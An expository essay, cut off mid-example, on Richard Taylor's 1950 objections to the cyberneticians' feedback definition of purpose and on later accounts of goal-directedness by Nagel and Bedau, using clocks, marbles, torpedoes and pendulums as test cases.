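# Richard Taylor's 1950 objections to the feedback definition of purpose, and the reply of Rosenblueth and Wiener

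## What did the cyberneticians claim about purpose, and how did Taylor come to answer them?

Teleology is the explanation of things by the ends they serve, as when someone says that a cat crouches in order to catch a mouse. By the 1940s the idea had a bad reputation among scientists, mainly because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to rescue it in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They defined purpose by the outward relation between a behaving thing and a goal, and reserved "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback, in which a thing's remaining error guides its next movement. On these definitions, a torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose in the same sense as the cat does.

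Seven years later a philosopher at Brown University objected. Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, found fault with nearly every definition in the essay. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, Taylor answered the reply, and the journal *Philosophy of Science* (1950) printed all three papers in its October issue. (Richard Taylor is not Charles Taylor, who also wrote on teleology.)

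### From gunnery to physiology

The 1943 essay grew out of war work. Wiener (1948) recalls in *Cybernetics* that he met Rosenblueth at monthly dinners on scientific method at the Harvard Medical School, to which the physicist Manuel Sandoval Vallarta brought colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Early in the war Wiener and Bigelow took up the control of anti-aircraft guns. An airplane flies at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shell, so the apparatus has to predict where the plane will be and point the gun there. The control system included a human gun-pointer and the target had a human pilot, so Wiener and Bigelow needed a description of human performance that would fit into the mathematics of the machine.

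They concluded that feedback is an extremely important factor in voluntary activity. Wiener's example is picking up a pencil. Nobody except perhaps an anatomist knows which muscles this takes, and nobody wills their contractions one by one. A person wills to pick up the pencil, and the amount by which it is not yet picked up then shrinks at each stage. The nervous system needs constant information about how much remains to be done, either from sight or from the sense of where one's limbs are. Patients who have lost that sense and have nothing to replace it cannot pick up the pencil.

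Engineers also knew how feedback fails. A steering mechanism that corrects too sharply overshoots, corrects back, overshoots further, and ends up oscillating wildly. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any patient does the same when reaching for something. He immediately named purpose tremor, a condition that often goes with injury to the cerebellum. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient who tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, but his hand swings more and more widely as the glass comes near, until the water spills. Wiener took the match as confirmation of their hypothesis about "at least some voluntary activity", which is as modest as the evidence requires. The similarity between the two failures is a good reason to think that reaching depends on feedback, but a much weaker reason to think that feedback is what makes reaching purposeful, since the patient who spills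 the water meant to drink it as much as anyone does.

In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) shows that the idea had forerunners. Edwin Holt and Ralph Barton Perry, two Harvard philosophers whose courses Wiener attended as a student, had looked for purpose in the relation between an animal's behavior and its environment. Perry was discussing the thermostat by 1917. He doubted, though, that keeping an equilibrium amounts to pursuing an end.

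### The definitions of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with what they call a behavioristic study, which examines an object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and how that output relates to its input (any outside event that modifies the object). This method leaves out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together, which they assign to a separate "functional" study. They then narrow their definitions step by step.

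Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define behavior as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. They concede that this is too broad to be useful until adjectives restrict it. Taylor remarked in a note that, on this definition, even a perfectly static object behaves if the things around it move. He was right, but this does little harm because their next step excludes such cases.

Behavior is active when the object itself supplies the output energy. A thrown stone is passive, since its energy comes from the throw. So is a soaring bird, which controls energy in the air around it. In the 1943 scheme only active behavior can be purposeful, so a bird would seem to have no purpose while soaring toward its nest. Nahas notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped this restriction in 1950 and allowed that passive behavior can be purposeful too.

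"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behavior as active behavior that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and calls all other active behavior purposeless, or random. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object has reached a "definite correlation", spatial or temporal, with some other thing or event. The torpedo's contact with the ship and the glass's arrival at the mouth would both be goals. The paper uses the word "correlation" only once and leaves it undefined, as Taylor pointed out. He read it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated when they stand in some mutual relation. Read that way, the requirement is easy to meet, because a thing that comes to rest anywhere stands in some relation to something.

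Teleological behavior is purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divide it further by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. They suggest that human beings may differ from other mammals partly in the higher orders of prediction they can reach.

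Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classify the behavior of animals and machines by the same scheme, and they count this among its merits. They grant that the two differ deeply in internal structure, since organisms consist largely of colloids and proteins and machines largely of metal. But they hold that the broad classes of outward behavior are the same in both, and that no one has yet found a characteristic unique to one group that would require a different method of study. Taylor refers to this view in his title as a "mechanistic conception".

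### How negative feedback works

Engineers used the word "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns to it as input. In certain electrical amplifiers this feedback is positive, meaning that the returning signal has the same sign as the original and adds to it without correcting it. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the narrower sense, in which the margin of error between an object's present state and a fairly specific goal controls what the object does. This feedback is negative because signals from the goal restrict outputs that would otherwise overshoot it.

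Suppose that a torpedo is running 40 degrees off the direction of its target, and that each correction removes half of whatever error remains. After one correction it is 20 degrees off, after two 10, after three 5. In symbols, with *e* for the error and *k* for the strength of the correction:

new *e* = old *e* − *k* × old *e*

Here *k* is ½, so after *n* corrections the error is 40 × (½)ⁿ degrees. The torpedo doesn't need a plan of the whole turn. If a current knocks it from 10 degrees off course to 16, the next correction brings it to 8, even though nobody foresaw the current. If the rudder were jammed, the torpedo would stay 40 degrees off.

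If *k* is 2.5, the first correction swings the torpedo through 100 degrees, so that it points 60 degrees off on the other side. The second swings it back to 90 degrees off on the original side, and each swing is wider than the last. In real machines, delay often causes this runaway oscillation, which Wiener and Bigelow had in mind when they questioned Rosenblueth.

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that both sides in 1950 largely accepted the concept of feedback on intuitive grounds, and that the critics aimed mainly at the black-box method and the choice of the word "teleological". Taylor paraphrased the concept, saying that an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behavior act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. He presented this as the same idea, but it is looser because it omits the goal, which the two sides went on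 to argue about.

### Purposeful is wider than teleological

The 1943 essay classes behavior controlled by negative feedback as "teleological," which is one kind of purposeful behavior. It also counts some behavior without feedback as purposeful, such as the strike of a snake, which is too quick to be corrected on the way. So the essay does not strictly define purpose as negative feedback, though it is easy to read it that way. Taylor saw the distinction, and explains in a note that one of his phrases may look redundant, but that the essay calls purposeful objects "teleological" only if negative feedback controls them.

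Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow are partly to blame for the confusion. On the same page where they divide purposeful behavior into feedback and non-feedback classes, they write that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", which, taken literally, would leave the non-feedback class empty. Their reason is that some signals from the goal must direct the behavior at some time. Nahas suggests that the meaning of "feedback" shifts here. On this reading, a signal from the goal sets off any purposeful act, while in a teleological act such signals go on modifying the behavior until the end. That fits their example of the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes. It fits less well with their other example, a machine that someone has set to run into a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. If any signal came from that goal, it presumably went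 to the person who aimed the machine.

Others treated "purposeful" and "teleological" as synonyms. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early paper on cybernetics, reports the essay's conclusion that "purposeful, or teleological, behavior is controlled by negative feedback". Anyone who tests the 1943 position has to keep the terms apart, because an example that counts against the definition of "purposeful" may not count against the definition of "teleological".

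### Why keep a vague concept?

Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that the phrase "may be interpreted" weakened their definition of purposeful behavior. They wrote that the definition was relatively vague "and hence operationally largely meaningless". A word has operational meaning when there is a procedure anyone can use to check whether it applies, so this was a large admission from scientists proposing a method. They kept the concept because they thought it useful, and they supported it in two ways.

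The first was an appeal to voluntary action. They argue that a person who decides to take a glass of water and carry it to the mouth selects a purpose, and does not command particular muscles to contract in a particular order. The person "trips" the purpose and the movements follow. They therefore call the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They add that physiologists had largely failed to explain voluntary activity, and suggest that this is because an experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain sets off the output pathways without setting off a purpose.

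This is thin evidence. The remark about brain stimulation is a conjecture about why other people's experiments had fallen short, and the authors report no test of it. The argument also starts from "awareness" of one's own voluntary activity, which is an odd foundation for a method restricted to inputs and outputs. At most, the argument shows that purpose is real in humans, and extending that conclusion to the torpedo requires a further argument.

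That argument was supposed to come from a comparison of machines. Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that all machines are purposeful, and their first example is the roulette wheel, which its makers design precisely to be purposeless. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed toward any specific final condition (Taylor would later use the clock against them). People use guns for definite purposes, but reaching a goal is not part of a gun's own performance, since one can also fire it at random. In contrast, they call machines such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", and say that engineers coined the word "servomechanism" for them.

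A person can aim a gun or a torpedo, but only the torpedo keeps adjusting its course to the target after it has left. That is a real difference, but whether it amounts to purpose is a separate question. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purpose by how someone may interpret a piece of behavior, yet its examples depend on what is intrinsic to the machine, and it does not explain how the two fit together.

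### Causes that lie in the future

The old complaint against teleology was that it runs causation backward. If the cat crouches because it will catch the mouse, a later event seems to produce an earlier one, and if the mouse gets away, the supposed cause never occurs. Rosenblueth and colleagues agree with scientists' rejection of backward causation but think they should have kept the concept of purpose. Purposefulness as they define it is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Their definition treats the goal as the condition in which the behavior ends, and doesn't require that condition to affect the behavior leading up to it.

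At each moment, the signal reaching the torpedo from the ship determines the present error, and that error moves the rudder. The hit comes last and causes none of the steering. A machine can therefore be both fully deterministic and teleological. The authors say this too, since the opposite of teleology, as they use the term, is non-teleology rather than determinism.

But they claim more than the torpedo example can establish. They say that purposefulness has nothing to do with causality, even in purposeful behavior without feedback. Nahas finds this very odd and considers several readings. They may have had in mind the circular causation of a feedback loop, but that fits only the teleological class, not the wider class of purposeful behavior. Or they may have taken talk of purpose to be a useful description that explains nothing. Nahas prefers a third reading, on which "cause" belongs to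 the study of an object's inner workings and "purpose" to the study of its outward behavior, so that calling a purpose a backward cause mixes two kinds of inquiry. The essay's last sentence supports this reading, since it assigns causality to "functional" relationships and teleology to behavior. On this reading they escape the old complaint, but saying that the torpedo turned in order to hit the ship would describe what it did and leave open what made it do so.

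### The exchange of October 1950

Wiener raised the essay's standing in 1948 with his book *Cybernetics*. There he presented the essay as the "statement of program" for a large body of experimental work, and as an almost ideal center for the research institute that he and Rosenblueth hoped to found. Without the book, philosophers might have paid little attention to a seven-page essay with so many loose ends.

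Taylor gives this as his reason for writing. He calls the essay highly original and provocative, and says its suggestions had since taken on a significance that was not fully apparent when it came out. Cybernetics was attracting more and more scientists and laymen, some of whom thought it revolutionary, and the men who wrote the essay were among its leading spokesmen. He quotes Wiener's sentence about the program and concludes that examining the essay should be of some interest.

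Taylor's *Comments* fill pages 310 to 317 of the October issue. Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, follows on pages 318 to 326, without Bigelow's name. Taylor's rejoinder, on pages 327 to 332, adds his own account of purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener open their reply with some exasperation, listing what Taylor had attacked: their criteria for purpose, their definition of behavior, their use of "correlation", their distinction between the vague and the general, and even their statement that a system may reach a final condition. They complain that there seemed to be little in the essay "to which he does not emphatically object".

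Taylor published his criticism in a journal with ties to the cyberneticians. The advisory board printed in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* includes M. S. Vallarta, from the Harvard dinners, and an "N. Weiner", surely a misspelling of Wiener. Walter Buckley's 1968 sourcebook, *Systems Research for Behavioral Science*, places Taylor's criticism directly after the 1943 essay.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if the thing always occurs with it. Having four sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since a long rectangle has four sides too. One purposeful act without feedback would refute the claim that feedback is necessary for purpose, and one purposeless thing with feedback would refute the claim that it is sufficient.

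Counterexamples are stronger objections to some of the 1943 definitions than to others. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow say openly that they are restricting the word "teleological", and a critic can call such a stipulation ill chosen but hardly false. Their definition of "purposeful" is more open to counterexamples. They trace the concept to people's awareness of their own voluntary acts and want to retain it, so it counts against them if their conditions admit things that nobody would call purposeful or exclude things that everybody would.

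Taylor argued that the conditions are not sufficient, because a clock that breaks down can meet them. He also argued that nobody can identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Finally, he questioned whether a goal must be an object in the surroundings. If it need not be, the conditions are not necessary either.

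## Does the definition count too many things as purposeful?

Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that a clock is purposeful, so a clock is a convenient test of their definition. If a clock can satisfy every clause, the definition is too broad by their own standard, and we can conclude this without settling what purpose really is. A single clause that is too broad might not matter, since another clause could exclude the cases it lets in, but Taylor thought that nearly all of the clauses were too broad.

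### "Behavior" and "correlation"

Taylor's point that a motionless object "behaves" when its neighbors move depends on which definition in the 1943 essay one uses. A few lines after the broad definition, Rosenblueth and colleagues restate it more narrowly, as any modification of an object that is detectable from outside. When a train passes a signal box, the distance between them changes but the box itself does not, so the box "behaves" only if a change of distance is enough.

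The authors could have kept the narrower wording without losing anything, because the requirement of active behavior excludes the box either way. Rosenblueth and Wiener dismissed some of Taylor's points as purely verbal, and that description fits this one.

The word "correlation" matters more, because the definition of a goal depends on it. Taylor mentioned a general sense, some mutual relation, and a stricter one, a constant relationship between kinds of things. People use the stricter sense when they say that mental states are correlated with brain processes, or one hand of a clock with the other. He added that the stricter sense would not alter the authors' argument.

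At first the stricter meaning seems to help them. Suppose a clock breaks down at the stroke of midnight. Its stopping coincides with another event, so it has reached a correlation in time in the general sense, but not in the strict one. The coincidence happened only once, and the next clock of the same make will break at some other hour.

But clocks can also stop with perfect regularity. If a clock runs for thirty hours on one winding and its owner always winds it at eight in the morning, it will always stop at two the next afternoon. Winding and stopping then have a constant relationship, yet nobody thinks the clock was aiming to stop. Taylor's remark therefore still holds, because tightening the word doesn't exclude clocks.

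### What makes a condition final?

Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude the clock because they see "no specific final condition toward which the movement of the clock strives". Taylor objected even to the statement that a system may reach a final condition. The word "final" does raise a difficulty that is not obvious, although his objection sounds like one made for its own sake.

If "final" means last in time, a clock has a final condition, the state in which it stops for good. The torpedo's contact with the ship is less clearly final, since an explosion follows and the wreckage sinks. A man who lifts a glass to his mouth then drinks and puts it down. Which of these conditions is last depends on when one stops watching. Taylor's rejoinder cites the philosopher C. A. Mace, who had argued in 1935 that one could plausibly call any state that actually results from such a process its goal.

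If "final" instead means the condition that the behavior is *for*, the definition sorts the examples correctly, since the torpedo steers in order to hit the ship and the clock does not tick in order to stop. But the definition then uses the idea of purpose to explain purpose. The verb "strives" has the same defect, because judging that the clock's movement does not strive toward its last state requires a test that the definition does not include.

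The word also leaves out cases the cyberneticians would want to keep. A thermostat may hold a room near 20 degrees all winter without ever finishing. Even a torpedo that halves its error with each correction never reduces it to zero by that rule alone.

Later theorists dropped the requirement. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Bedau describes their approach as requiring only that a goal-directed system oscillate around its goal or keep getting closer to it. This change makes sense for thermostats, but many things settle toward some state without having a goal.

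### Vague or merely too general?

The two sides also disagreed over the difference between vague and general terms, which affects what kind of repair the definition needs. "Vehicle" is general because it covers both bicycles and oil tankers. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from the rest. Drawing a precise boundary fixes a vague term but not one that is too general, because the cases it wrongly includes lie well inside the boundary.

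The 1943 definition of behavior is deliberately general. Rosenblueth and Wiener call the phrase "may be interpreted" vague, but the more serious problem seems to be that it is too broad. Someone can interpret almost any movement as directed to wherever it ends up. A clock that stops at midnight clearly fits the phrase, so the definition needs another condition to exclude it, not just more exact wording.

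The definition's wording is also inconsistent. Rosenblueth and colleagues call behavior purposeful if it *may be* interpreted as directed to a goal, and purposeless if it *is not* interpreted that way. The movement of a clock that nobody has ever thought about is therefore both purposeful, because someone could interpret it as directed to a goal, and purposeless, because nobody does. Using the same verb in both places would remove the contradiction, but either choice leaves a problem. "May be" would make nearly everything count as purposeful, and "is" would make a purpose depend on whether an observer happens to have interpreted the behavior that way.

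### The marble and the clock

The definition's clauses work better together than separately. A marble released on the inside wall of a bowl rolls down, rocks back and forth, and comes to rest at the bottom. A clock with a wound spring stands beside the bowl and will break down at midnight.

The marble and the clock both behave, since the marble and the clock's hands move relative to their surroundings. The next clause of the definition requires active behavior, which the object itself powers. The clock's behavior is active even though its energy came from whoever wound it, because Rosenblueth and colleagues expressly allow an object to store energy from an input, so long as the input does not drive the output directly. The marble's behavior is passive, like that of their soaring bird, because it has no energy supply of its own and gravity moves it.

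So the requirement of active behavior excludes the marble but not the clock. But this result depends on what counts as the object. Lifting the marble up the wall stores energy much as winding the spring does, and the marble releases it on the way down. Physicists assign this energy to the marble and the earth together, because it depends on the distance between them. The energy therefore comes from outside the object if the object is the marble alone, but from inside, as in the clock, if the object also includes the bowl and the earth.

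The 1943 method begins with any object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings for study", so the object can be either the marble alone or the marble and bowl together. But a goal has to be a correlation with *another* object or event, and if the bowl is part of the behaving object, its bottom no longer counts as another object. The correlation would have to be with something outside the bowl, such as a church bell that happens to strike just as the marble comes to rest.

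The clock example needs no such maneuver. When the clock breaks at midnight, it reaches its last state at that moment, and anyone may interpret its movement as directed to stopping then. That interpretation would be silly, but the definition does not require a sensible one. The clock is therefore purposeful under the definition as written, although Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow say that clocks are not.

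They could reply that the clock's movement is not really *directed* to midnight, and that is true. Suppose that a worn gear will give out after a certain number of turns, which would bring the clock to midnight. If someone holds the mechanism still for ten minutes at eleven o'clock, the gear gives out ten minutes late. The clock does not speed up to make up the lost time, whereas a target-seeking torpedo turns back toward its target when it is knocked off course.

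This test detects negative feedback, and it shows that the clock is not teleological in the 1943 sense, so the counterexample does not affect the narrower definition. But Rosenblueth and Wiener cannot use feedback to repair the wider definition of "purposeful", because they want it to include behavior without feedback, such as the strike of a snake or the motion of a machine that someone has set to run into a light it cannot detect.

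That machine is a problem for their account in any case. They deny that a gun is purposeful because hitting a target is not part of the gun's own performance. By the same reasoning, reaching the light is not part of the machine's own performance, because the machine cannot adjust its path to the light.

Rosenblueth and Wiener made this problem worse in 1950 by allowing passive behavior to be purposeful too. This was a reasonable concession to the example of the soaring bird, but it removed the requirement of activity that had excluded the marble. Taylor's rejoinder describes their "teleological purpose" as something that certain active objects exhibit, so they apparently still required activity for the narrower class. The marble would then be purposeful but not teleological, though most people would not call a marble purposeful at all.

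### A torpedo on a rope

Taylor also had a counterexample for the narrower class. In it, a ship pulls in a torpedo by a rope attached to the torpedo's nose. Like a target-seeking torpedo, this torpedo reaches the ship and gets back into line if something knocks it aside, but only because the rope pulls it.

The marble shows how close the likeness can be. Near the bottom of a bowl, the force that pushes a marble back is roughly

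force = *m* × *g* × *x* ÷ *R*

where *m* is the marble's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *x* its distance from the lowest point, and *R* the radius of the bowl's curve. A marble twice as far out meets twice the force. Now fill the bowl with thick syrup, so that the marble creeps back at a speed proportional to that force, and suppose that it covers half of the remaining distance each second. If it starts 4 centimeters out, it is 2 centimeters out after one second, 1 after two, and half a centimeter after three. The torpedo that halved its error with each correction followed the same rule, with degrees in place of centimeters. Anyone who recorded only positions could not tell from the figures which of the two had a steering mechanism. This is awkward for a method that sets internal structure aside.

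Taylor paraphrases negative feedback loosely, requiring only that the effects of an object's behavior oppose what it is doing. This makes the definition seem to count more things as purposeful than it does. A marble climbing the wall of the bowl nearly fits his paraphrase, because the slope gets steeper and pushes it down harder. But Rosenblueth and colleagues require that signals from the goal restrict the object's output and that the output energy be the object's own.

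Together, these two requirements separate the torpedo from the marble. A faint sound from the ship can control a powerful motor, although the sound supplies none of the force that turns the torpedo. If the battery is dead, the sound still arrives but the torpedo stays off course. The marble's signal and power cannot be separated in this way, because the slope that indicates its error also pushes it. The rope that tows a torpedo is like the slope, and giving that torpedo its own engine would not change this if the rope still did the turning.

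Taylor's rope therefore counts against a definition that requires only a reliable return to the target, but not against the full 1943 definition of teleological behavior. Its authors could have defended the full definition by insisting on the activity clause, but they never say what a signal is or how it differs from an ordinary push.

### Self-adjustment without purpose

Some machines, such as a thermostat or the governor of a steam engine, plainly satisfy the narrower definition. Taylor could not dismiss these with a contrived example, so he had to say that a machine can use its own error to regulate itself and still have no purpose.

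Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had never said what he took purpose to be, and that this weakened his criticism. In his rejoinder, Taylor admitted the omission but denied that it weakened his criticism. He was right about the clock, because "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) denies that a clock is purposeful, so he didn't need a theory of his own. He was less clearly right about the thermostat, because the two sides disagree about whether it is purposeful, and a reader without an account of purpose has little reason to side with either.

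Taylor did give an account in the rejoinder, and he cited some predecessors. Stevenson Smith's 1914 paper, *Regulation in Behavior*, contained many examples of the behavior that Rosenblueth and Wiener called teleological. Smith never connected these examples with purpose and described them only as cases of auto-adjustment.

Smith's example shows that a scientist can describe self-correcting systems fully enough without the word "purpose", but the word could still be correct, just as the heart is a pump even if we can describe its workings without calling it one. The precedent helps Taylor mainly by shifting the burden of proof, since anyone who wants to add "and it has a purpose" to Smith's descriptions should be able to say what we learn from the addition. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would answer that we learn that the machine belongs in the same class as the cat and the man lifting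 a glass.

The other predecessor was Perry, whose 1917 paper, according to Taylor, examined virtually the same thesis. *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* starts from a provisional definition on which an action is purposeful when it is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. Perry rejects equating purpose with systematic unity because that leaves out what is distinctive of purpose. By his definition, a thermostat qualifies only if it expects something. The definition is easy to apply to clocks and marbles, but in harder cases one must decide what can have expectations.

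To emphasize the similarity between machines and human agents, Rosenblueth and Wiener described a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behavior whether a human being drove it or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it.

The difference may be small for someone who wants to predict where the car will go. But the example assumes the purpose in its first sentence, and Taylor doubted whether following a man is enough to give a car such a purpose. He granted that the reply had made Rosenblueth and Wiener's position considerably clearer and had removed some of the obstacles to accepting it, but he thought it had left fundamental questions unanswered.

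### Nagel's conditions

Later philosophers kept the idea that a system's response to disturbance reveals its goals, but tried to state it without the loose wording of the 1943 paper. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel did so in 1961 and again in 1977. According to Bedau, Nagel held that the behavior of a goal-directed system is *plastic* and *persistent*. It is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts when something inside or outside it threatens to keep it from the goal.

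Bedau illustrates this with a mammal's blood, which stays about 90 percent water. In the simplified account he takes from Nagel, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change until the blood is again about 90 percent water. In his terms, drinking and sweating exert deflecting forces, and the kidneys and muscles exert restoring forces.

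Plasticity and persistence exclude the midnight clock, which the 1943 clauses admit. The clock cannot reach the state of being stopped at midnight from different starting points, and it does not adjust if someone delays it. But these two marks also admit the marble, which the 1943 clauses exclude, because it can roll to the bottom from any side of the bowl and comes back if someone flicks it away.

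Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. An equilibrium system tends toward a steady state, and nearly all such systems are plastic and persistent with respect to that state. Some, like the mechanism that regulates the amount of water in the blood, seem to have a goal, but others, like a marble in a bowl or a pendulum coming to rest, do not.

Nagel admitted that if every equilibrium system counted as goal-directed, so would "well nigh all processes", and the concept would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that a faulty system would count as having the wrong goal. If a broken thermostat held a room steadily at 35 degrees, its goal would be 35 degrees, and nobody could call it broken.

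Nagel's remedy was a third condition, the independence of variables. Within certain limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. In a still, rigid bowl, the marble's position fixes how hard the slope pushes it back, so the two cannot vary separately. The condition reflects the idea that marbles and pendulums are too simple to have goals. But Nagel's formula doesn't specify which variables must be independent of which, and Bedau tries several readings.

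### Bedau's pendulums

Requiring that at least two independent variables govern the system would exclude the marble and the simple pendulum, but it would still admit pendulums that have no goal. Bedau describes one whose bob hangs from a rubber band that stretches and shrinks with the temperature. Temperature and gravity both affect the swing, and neither determines the other. He hangs another pendulum from a balloon, which drifts up and down with the atmospheric pressure, so the pull of gravity on the bob varies slightly. Changes in length and air resistance affect most real pendulums, so the condition excludes only idealized ones.

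The obvious answer is that temperature and altitude don't matter, because gravity alone brings the bob back. The definition could therefore require two independent *restoring* forces, like the kidneys and muscles that act on the blood. This would exclude the rubber and balloon pendulums, but Bedau then makes the bob of steel and puts a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism independently draw the bob back to its resting point, but adding a magnet to a pendulum does not give it a goal either.

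One could also require the restoring forces to be coordinated, which gravity and magnetism are not. This would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood. The kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water and not to each other, so they are no better coordinated than the magnet and gravity. Bedau holds that the requirement is also too broad, because some complex equilibrium systems would meet it.

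On another reading, the forces that restore a system must be independent of the forces that disturb it. This condition excludes every pendulum discussed so far, because in each of them the restoring force matches the disturbing one. But it also excludes the systems it was supposed to pick out, because a good regulator matches its response to the disturbance. The more water a healthy animal takes in, for example, the more its kidneys remove.

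Nagel had an answer to this by 1977, after criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. He required the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent apart from the balance that the system brings about. His example was the governor that James Watt used on steam engines, whose spinning arms spread apart as the engine speeds up and cut back the steam. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because the two are linked only by the way someone built the machine and not by a law of nature.

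Bedau replies that if the bowl is broken, pushing the marble aside no longer produces a force that brings it back. So this balance, too, depends on how the parts are arranged and not on the laws of nature alone. The reply seems sound. A bowl is a less interesting arrangement than a governor, but Nagel's condition requires only that the balance disappear when the arrangement does.

The last proposal, which Bedau finds in the work of Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between disturbance and restoration must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds with a pendulum made from a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon above a battery-powered electromagnet. He suspends the whole pendulum from a second one, moves everything into a chamber without gravity, and replaces the battery with a generator driven by a distant waterfall. He then makes the temperature in the chamber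 depend on the number of vehicles crossing the Golden Gate Bridge. The device is still a pendulum, even though the causal connection is now complicated and indirect.

This is good evidence that complexity alone does not give a system a goal. Bedau draws the stronger conclusion that no facts about a system's internal causal workings settle whether it is goal-directed. He suggests that the marble and the pendulums are not goal-directed because their behavior need not be of value to anything.

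Taylor's pendulums do not quite show that the definition counts too many things as purposeful, at least not the definition of 1943. Most of them are passive, so the activity clause would exclude them without any help from Nagel. Only the version with the battery supplies its own energy, if the battery counts as part of the object. But nothing in that version measures how far the bob is from its resting point and adjusts the current to match. The traffic on the bridge affects the temperature, but it carries no information about the bob.

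Bedau knows that the 1943 definition relies on a feedback loop, and he says in a note that similar conclusions apply to accounts of that kind. Testing this claim would require adding a sensor that detects the bob's position and a circuit that strengthens the magnet as the bob moves away. Few people would hesitate to say that the earlier pendulums have no goal, but this one would be a servomechanism, and Taylor and the cyberneticians disagreed about whether such machines have goals.

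## Who decides what a machine's goal is?

A servomechanism reduces its error, and an error is a distance from some particular state. To say that a torpedo is 40 degrees off course, someone has to know which course is right. Taylor suggested in his first paper that, with lifeless things, people know this by tacitly bringing in human purposes, and he repeated the charge in his rejoinder.

The charge is serious because the cyberneticians wanted one definition of purpose for both people and machines. If an observer has to ask what a machine's makers wanted before applying the definition to it, the observer has found the makers' purpose rather than the machine's.

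### From a record of movements to a goal

Suppose an observer who knows nothing about navies records a torpedo's whole run. The torpedo passes a buoy, levels off at a depth of five meters, touches a hull and explodes. Each event puts it in what the 1943 definition calls a "definite correlation" with something else, but the observer has to pick one as the goal. Taylor's argument, spelled out, is that nothing in the record determines which one to pick. People choose the hull because they know what torpedoes are for, and so they bring a human purpose into a description that was supposed to cover only inputs and outputs.

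Taylor cited two earlier papers. Y. H. Krikorian's *Teleology and Causality* (1949) also discusses the difficulty about human purposes, and Mace's *Mechanical and Teleological Causation* (1935) argues that any actual result can pass for the goal. Mace's point is more damaging, because if any result can be the goal, saying that a process reached its goal means only that it had a result.

The weak step is the claim that the record leaves the choice of goal open. That is true of a single run, but an observer can also experiment. The torpedo still reaches the ship after she moves it, but no longer passes the buoy after she moves that. After enough trials, she can rule out the buoy as the goal without knowing what torpedoes are for.

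With further trials, she might reach a different answer from the navy's. Suppose the torpedo steers by sound, and she lowers a loudspeaker playing engine noise into empty water. The torpedo goes to the loudspeaker. Judging by behavior alone, she should conclude that its goal is the source of the noise, whereas most people would have said it was the ship. So experiments can identify a goal for some machines, although not always the one people have in mind. Taylor seems to be right about how people usually name a machine's goal, but it doesn't follow that there is no other way to find one.

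### Machines that misfire

A machine's goal is harder to identify when the machine fails to reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light but corrects too sharply, so it swings ever more widely and misses. Since its movements carry it away from the light, they may not show that the light was its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues begin their description by saying that the machine "is designed with the purpose of impinging upon a moving luminous goal". They identify the goal by the designer's purpose, which is just what Taylor said people do.

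They compare this machine with the patient whose hand swings until the water spills. Nobody needs to consult a designer to learn the patient's purpose, because the examiner asked him to bring the glass to his mouth and he knows what he was trying to do. Taylor remarks in a note to the rejoinder that an agent need not wait to observe his own behavior and infer his purpose from it. The patient still knows his purpose when his movements fail, whereas the machine has no such knowledge to report.

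The cyberneticians could still have identified the machine's goal without relying on its designer. They attribute its failure to poorly damped feedback, which becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. A light that moves more slowly might not set off those oscillations, and an observer could then watch the same machine reach it. That would be good evidence of the machine's goal, even though the machine fails under other conditions.

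This answer does not help with a machine that never succeeds under any conditions. Consider a torpedo with a microphone on each side of its nose and a circuit that turns the rudder toward the louder side. Let θ be the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the ship. As a simplified rule, suppose that

rate of turn = −*k* × sin θ

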